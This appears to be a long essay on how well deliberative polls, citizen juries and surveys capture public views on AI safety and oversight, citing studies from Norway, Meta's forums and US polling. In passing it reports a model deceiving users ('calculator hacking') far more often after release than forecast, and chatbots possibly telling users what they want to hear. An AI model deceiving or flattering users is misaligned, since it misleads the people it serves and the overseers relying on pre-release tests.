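In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, researchers held two deliberative polls in Norway on using AI in public services. *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) reports data on 118 participants and a control group of 89. The participants considered whether the authorities should use AI to help decide where refugees settle, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to release on parole. Each small group discussed the issues and voted on two questions for the experts. A moderator then asked the most popular ones.

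The table shows average support on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

| Use of AI | Participants | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 → 5.22 | 4.19 → 4.26 |
| Inviting people on sick leave | 4.32 → 5.17 | 4.00 → 4.06 |
| Granting parole | 3.58 → 4.49 | 3.49 → 3.42 |

Support rose by nearly a point in each case but hardly changed in the control group. For parole, the average participant went from slightly opposed to slightly in favor. According to the summary on CDDRL's website, people became more supportive after learning more about the concrete uses.

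However, the researchers measured knowledge by asking people how well they knew the subject. Participants' ratings of their own knowledge of AI rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, while the control group's stayed the same. These ratings measure confidence, which Chen and colleagues' videos also raised. The Norwegian study is good evidence that a day of deliberation increased support and made people feel better informed. It doesn't show that they could explain how a parole algorithm might go wrong, or that they became more supportive because of what they learned rather than because they found the experts reassuring.

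People in Meta's forums also generally became more positive about AI after deliberating. The lab's 2026 report compares ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, and in all of them the share of people who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose, by between 1 percentage point in South Africa and 12 in Turkey. The comparison includes no figures for control groups. But an evening with Nate Soares at Harvard moved opinion the other way, so what people conclude may depend a good deal on whom they listen to.

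### Who chooses the experts?

Critics can reasonably object that a sponsor could get the answer it wants by choosing the briefing and the experts. Even an accurate briefing can omit important facts. In the 2023 forum, the same advisory committee checked the briefing and supplied many of the experts, so anything its members overlooked might have gone unmentioned all weekend.

Meta replies that its process helps guard against bias and that it designs and runs the forums with Stanford. For the forum on agents, outside academics and civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. The panels include experts who disagree, and participants can ask about things the briefing left out. Most participants seem to think the process is fair. At the 2025 forum on wearables, over 90% agreed that the platform gave everyone a chance to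 take part, and only 20% agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

These are good answers to the charge that the organizers push people towards one side of a proposal, but weaker answers to complaints about which proposals are on the list. People can tell when a moderator is pushing them, but they may not notice a missing subject, especially one they had never heard of. The 2023 agenda covered chatbots' sources, personalities, jokes and romances. It left out the question of how a company should test a system for hidden faults before releasing it. The omission isn't sinister, since Meta wanted advice on product design, but even a perfectly balanced briefing would not have added that question.

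Organizers could test how much the briefing matters by having two teams each write one, with the sponsor's critics choosing one of the teams. The 2023 forum had 166 small groups, and in a similar forum, organizers could randomly assign each version to half the groups. If both halves ended up with similar opinions and test scores, the objection would be much weaker.

Participants can also listen to a debate that is already going on. In October 2023, the public engagement firm HVM announced a People's Panel on AI for the following month. According to HVM's *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023), the Sortition Foundation would choose 12 members of the public at random. They would attend events at the AI Fringe, which ran alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit, and then publish a verdict with recommendations. Connected by Data organized the panel, with support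 from bodies including the Mozilla Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

A panel like this hears experts speaking to each other as well as to the public, which may expose it to arguments that a briefing would play down. Someone still decides who speaks at the events and which ones the panel attends, so the problem of selection remains. And with 12 people, one person changing their mind moves the result by about eight percentage points. Such a panel is better for learning what reasons people give than how common an opinion is.

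### Who turns up?

People who give up a weekend to discuss AI may not be typical of the public. Chang and colleagues describe their participants as highly representative and say that the results apply to each country's whole population. They weighted the answers to match the population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this weighting can't correct for differences in interest in AI. YouGov's panels consist of people who chose to join, and only 9% of those surveyed for the forum took part.

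The participants seem to have been unusual. About 60% of the Americans had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot by October 2023, whereas Pew found that about half of American adults still didn't use chatbots in 2026. The questions aren't identical, but the gap is hard to explain if the forum attracted a cross-section of the country.

Comparing participants with the control group doesn't settle this, because everyone in the control group had also said they were interested. The two groups also weren't perfectly matched. Random assignment alone couldn't keep them alike, since only 39% of the people invited to the forum came, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. At the start, German participants scored more than a point lower than the control group on willingness to let informed users do as they like with chatbots, including having romances with them. Subtracting the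 control group's change from the participants' change corrects for different starting points, as long as both groups would have changed by the same amount without the forum.

The Norwegian researchers drew 24,001 people at random and recruited 207 of them. According to official records, 61% of those who took part had higher education and 81% had voted in the last national election, compared with 36% and 69% of those who did not take part. Reweighting the results by age, gender and county made almost no difference, but the weights did not include education, so this doesn't show what would have happened with fewer graduates.

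The organizers can fairly reply that ordinary surveys have volunteers too, and that a sample which matches the public on most characteristics is far better than a meeting open to anyone. But the bias may matter more for some conclusions than for others. If keen, well-educated people struggle to say how a chatbot works after a weekend of teaching, the rest of the public would probably do no better. The participants' support for a policy is less safe to generalize, because it could reflect the same enthusiasm that brought them to the event.

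### Ten minutes with a chatbot

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked whether talking to an AI system changes people's opinions in the same direction as deliberation does. They took 65 proposals from four earlier Stanford polls, including the American part of Meta's 2023 forum. 4,088 Americans each gave their opinions on one group of proposals, chatted with one of six language models, and gave their opinions again. Three quarters were assigned to discuss the proposals with the model, and the rest to talk about travel.

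The chats lasted ten minutes on average. Support for each proposal tended to move in the same direction after the chats as it had in the deliberative polls. Conversations about travel did not produce this pattern, so simply using a chatbot doesn't explain the result. The six models had much the same influence, although people liked some of them more than others.

Hewitt and colleagues treat deliberation as a standard for good influence, and see the match as a sign that the models mostly informed people rather than manipulated them. They don't claim that the two processes work the same way, and they accept that experts must choose what goes into a deliberative poll's briefing, a choice nobody can make neutrally. If a briefing and the chatbots leaned the same way, the two would agree even though neither was fair.

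The result may mean that a short chat conveys the main considerations people would have met over a weekend. It could also mean that opinion moves so easily in the expected direction that the shift after a weekend is hardly any evidence of how much people learned. The experiment doesn't show which is true, because it measured opinions and not knowledge.

The one clear difference was that the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the original polls, but stayed about the same after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that chatbots may be more likely than people with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear. Someone who misunderstands AI deception could have the same problem, since an agreeable chatbot may be slower to correct them than a stranger in a small group.

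## What can governments and companies fairly ask the public about AI safety?

At its forums, Meta asked people how chatbots should behave, but not how a company should test them for hidden faults. One defense of that choice is that testing is a job for experts. The strength of that defense depends on which questions about AI safety the public can sensibly answer, and people who have thought about this disagree.

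### Can the public choose values and leave facts to experts?

Defenders of citizens' assemblies on AI often want the public to make the value judgments and experts to handle the technical work. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) explains that people who deliberate mostly make normative or political decisions, not technical ones. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes giving residents power over the objectives, constraints and permitted risks of AI systems in public spaces, while experts work within those limits.

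This makes sense in many cases, because nobody is an expert on how much risk other people should bear. An assembly that meets over several weekends would be poorly suited to diagnosing an urgent technical failure, but it could set limits for officials in advance and later judge whether they kept to them.

The foundation accepts that nobody can separate values from facts completely, since technical decisions affect who benefits and who is harmed. Choosing how much undetected deception to accept involves both. Suppose a panel decides that a chatbot may deceive users at most five times in 100,000 replies. Someone then has to decide whether calculator hacking counts as deception when the sum is right, which depends partly on what users are entitled to know, and estimate how often it happens, including the cases nobody catches. Before GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies,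 which would have met the panel's limit. The real figure after release was 35.2, about seven times the limit.

The panel could deal with this by also deciding how cautious to be when an estimate may be wrong. For example, it might allow a release only if the model would still meet the limit with ten times as many cases as predicted. GPT-5.4 would have failed that test. Lay people can leave the estimate to experts, but they can decide how cautious to be only if they know that checks miss things and roughly how badly.

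### Can voters rely on people they trust?

Voters may not need to understand AI if someone trustworthy does. *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia, 1994) surveyed Californians voting on five complicated proposals for insurance reform. Badly informed voters who had certain information shortcuts voted much like well-informed ones. Knowing the insurance industry's position, for example, can substitute for knowing what a proposal contains. Lupia and his colleague Mathew McCubbins told Newswise (1998) that a reasoned choice requires "the ability to predict the consequences of actions", not full information.

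Shortcuts work only under certain conditions. Lupia (2004) explains that a speaker normally persuades people only if they think the speaker knows the subject and shares their interests. Other things can make up for missing trust, such as a way to check the claim, a penalty for lying, or a visible sacrifice by the speaker to make the claim.

Critics object that AI experts disagree and often have a stake in the answer. Voters can still use an interested party's position as a shortcut if they can see which outcome would benefit that party. When electricity companies spend millions to defeat an energy law, people can guess why. An AI company's call for safety rules is harder to interpret, because the company may want to protect the public or to burden its competitors. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), only 9% of respondents thought that companies proposed regulations mainly to protect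 the public. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% weren't sure.

When a government and a company disagree about AI safety, the public may not know enough to choose between them. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) describes a dispute at the time between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model. Asked whom they trusted more to judge its safety, 30% of respondents chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation. Trust in scientists may not settle such disputes, because a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey by Eom and colleagues (2026) found that Democrats and Republicans differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

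Many people want AI oversight but may not know whom to trust with it. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, and 78% rated it at least six out of ten. But when asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, the most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpret this as having no opinion, though it could also mean distrusting every option. Operating a system is also a different job from overseeing it, and someone might want a private company to operate it and a government agency to oversee it.

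There is also doubt about how much shortcuts help. For *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins interviewed 1,002 San Diego voters as they left the polls in 2008. Proposition 7, on that year's ballot, would have required utilities to get half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. The researchers asked voters whether they favored much more renewable energy even at higher prices, then compared the answers with their votes. They also asked two factual questions about the measure and checked whether voters knew that the utilities opposed it.

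As Lupia's work would predict, people who knew the utilities' position voted much like people who knew the facts. But neither group was more likely to vote in line with its own preference than people who knew nothing about the measure. Overall, 26.4% voted against their stated preference. This was much more common among people who favored renewable energy (35.7%) than among those who didn't (12.5%), perhaps because voters tend to reject a complicated measure to be safe. Some supporters of renewable energy may also have had good reasons to dislike this particular law.

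This was one measure in one city, but the results suggest that voters can know a shortcut without using it well. Lupia's original result may also depend on how the survey scored knowledge. In a re-analysis, jbroad points out that people got higher marks for leaving questions unanswered.

### Does ignorance rule the public out?

Others conclude that public input is unreliable because people don't understand the technology. They can point out that most Americans don't know how a chatbot produces an answer. Someone who supports human oversight because they think a reviewer catches every mistake might change their mind after learning that reviewers miss some.

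One reply is that the people who would decide in the public's place have similar gaps in their knowledge. Only 21% of the AI experts whom Field surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence". There is less evidence about officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) mentions only one earlier study of what American policymakers think about AI, a survey of 690 local officials. Like the public, those officials had mixed views that depended on what the AI was used for. These results don't show how well officials understand AI, and no published study appears to have asked them anything like the street-light question.

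If officials and engineers share the public's gaps in understanding, a government can't assume that they would give better answers. The public's answers would still be no more reliable, and officials and engineers may find the gaps easier to fill, since engineers have the background to learn quickly and officials have staff to brief them.

Different questions about AI safety require different knowledge. A person can decide whether a chatbot should disclose that it is one, or whether a company should pay for the harm its product does, without knowing how a model learns. They need to know more to decide whether six weeks of testing is enough. The Proposition 7 study gives some reason for optimism, because nearly three quarters of voters chose in line with their own preferences although only 2.4% could answer all three questions about the measure. Ignorance is therefore a good reason to distrust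 some answers, and researchers can find out which ones by checking whether people's preferences change once they understand the subject.

### Who decides what the problem is?

All of this assumes that someone else has already chosen the question. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a citizen jury in Brussels that considered a hypothetical AI system for sharing out electricity during shortages. The researchers told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether anyone should use AI for this at all. One juror complained afterwards that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary".

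The jurors heard from a computer scientist and a legal scholar, but not from members of local energy-sharing groups. They produced a list of principles, such as fairness and privacy. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that it resembles the abstract lists experts write.

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that public agencies have become good at recording what communities say about AI without letting it limit what the agencies do. Better lessons would not have solved this problem. *AI Literacy* (2026) makes a related complaint that most frameworks for teaching people about AI neglect how they can take part in governing it.

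The researchers in Brussels had a practical reason for the restriction, because their project was about an AI system. A jury free to discuss anything might also spend a weekend on jobs and privacy and never ask whether tests can find hidden faults, which may be the question a government needs answered. An organizer could explain the main ways AI systems fail, let participants add or remove questions, and get the agency to promise a written reply to each recommendation.

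Consulting the public takes time and money. Of the 20 jurors selected in Brussels, 14 came to the first eight-hour session and 9 to the third. *The urban right to AI* argues that cities already pay to consult people about physical infrastructure, and could spend more on consultation for riskier AI systems.

Whom an organization asks also matters. Anthropic interviewed 81,000 Claude users before its first survey of the general public, which included people who don't use AI. Users can say what they want from a product, but AI systems also affect people who never chose to use them, such as the Philadelphia police officers who received the false tip.

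### What do people think a poll is asking?

Polls are much cheaper than juries, but people may interpret the same question differently. In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 Americans in October 2025 whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked respondents what they had been thinking of when they answered.

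| What people considered | More benefits than drawbacks | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 31% | 39% |

Most people pictured chatbots, while others pictured fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic. The bigger difference was between those who thought only about individual use and the 36% who also considered society. Thinking about society may have made people more critical, but people who already disliked AI may have been more likely to mention society when asked to explain themselves.

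Pollsters sometimes give respondents a particular picture of AI through the way they define it. The survey in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) defined AI as "the ability of computers to learn and act like humans", which could make respondents think of a robot when the policy in question is about software that screens job applications. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* suggests giving different respondents different definitions to see how much their answers change.

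The wording of a survey question doesn't always change the answers. In an older survey of 2,000 Americans, the research group GovAI asked some people whether "AI" needed careful management and others about "robots" or "AI and robots", and the answers did not differ. But it is easy to agree that any powerful machine needs careful management. People's pictures of AI could have more effect on their answers to a question about who should inspect it and what inspectors should look for.

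### What Germans and Americans want from AI moderation

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) avoided some of this vagueness in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* by asking about particular features. In March 2024, they asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans to rate how important four features were when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). The features concern moderation, meaning how developers adjust what a system produces.

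| Feature | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently accurate and reliable information | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias and treat groups fairly | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Americans and Germans both cared most about accuracy and safety, although Germans put safety slightly ahead. Americans rated every feature higher, but for social values the gap disappeared once Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accounted for other differences between respondents. Women rated safety about half a point higher than men did. People who strongly supported free speech also tended to care more about accuracy and safety. This surprised the researchers, because such people often oppose moderation on social media. They may not think of a chatbot's output as speech that needs protecting.

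People who used AI more rated all four features higher, especially in Germany. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think experience gives people a better understanding of what AI does to society. But they didn't measure understanding, and regular chatbot users know little more than other people about how chatbots work. The researchers also attribute the differences between countries to Americans' greater involvement with AI, which is hard to establish by comparing only two countries.

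A company could reasonably conclude that customers care more about accuracy than about a chatbot that promotes good values. It couldn't tell how much accuracy they would give up for safety, since people could rate everything as very important. The survey also provides little evidence about alignment in the sense of a system pursuing the right goal, because the safety item is about harmful content and accuracy is different from honesty. People answered as customers choosing a service, and as citizens they might want something different from a law.

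### Rewriting a question about oversight

Almost every poll finds high support for AI oversight, but it is easy to read too much into these results. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 97% of Americans want AI safety and security to be subject to rules, but the poll did not ask which rules. Verasight's June 2026 poll found 89% support for independent review, but the question offered no "not sure" option, so unsure respondents had to take a side. About a week earlier, AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, gave arguments for and against a formal safety review and found 65% support, with 15% not sure. These differences in question design may explain some of the gap between the two polls, but their samples and proposals also differed.

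Some of AIPI's questions are hard to interpret. For example, 84% agreed with a statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. A person who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to prepare for it has no good way to answer. In a clearer question, AIPI asked whether companies should choose if the government tests their most advanced models before release, or whether the law should require a review. Respondents favored the legal requirement by 65% to 22%, with majorities in both parties.

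A policymaker can conclude from this answer that voters prefer mandatory review to voluntary review. But the answer doesn't show what they expect a review to achieve. A voter who thinks that passing proves a system safe may feel betrayed when an approved system fails.

Pollsters could find out more by putting a comprehension question first: "Before release, testers give an AI system thousands of tasks and look for dangerous or dishonest behavior. Suppose it passes every test. What does that show?" People would choose one of these answers:

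- It will behave well wherever people use it.
- It behaved well on those tasks but could behave badly in situations the tests didn't cover.
- It is hiding something.
- Nothing, because tests can't tell us anything about AI.
- Don't know.

The second answer is correct. Everyone would then answer AIPI's original question, whichever answer they had chosen. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people get the first question right, and 65% of all 1,000 again prefer required review. These invented figures show two ways that could happen.

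| | Support among the 400 who were right | Support among the other 600 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 70% | 62% | 65% |
| Result B | 45% | 78% | 65% |

The original poll would report results A and B identically. With result A, a policymaker could conclude that support for required review doesn't depend on misunderstanding what a pass means. With result B, much of the support comes from people who misunderstood this or didn't know, so that support may be fragile. The people who answered correctly may want something stronger than a review before release, such as continued checks afterwards, or may think a review isn't worth the delay. The policymaker would need to ask them which.

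Neither result would show that explaining the limits of testing changes people's minds, because those who answered correctly may also differ in education or politics. To find out, pollsters could first give a short explanation to a random half of the sample. An earlier poll by the Program for Public Consultation (2024) briefed people on two approaches to regulation, acting after a product causes harm and trying to prevent harm in advance, before asking about particular proposals. A comprehension question would show whether people had understood the explanation, but it might also prompt them to think about the limits of tests, so half of them should answer it after giving their preference.

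Some people will object that including a comprehension question in a poll resembles the literacy tests that some American states once used to keep Black citizens from voting. A poll takes away nobody's vote, but a company could quote low scores as a reason to ignore the public. Pollsters can make that harder by reporting everyone's preferences first and using the comprehension question only to interpret them. They should also let the sponsor's critics check the answer key, because even "guessing the next word" turned out to be disputed.
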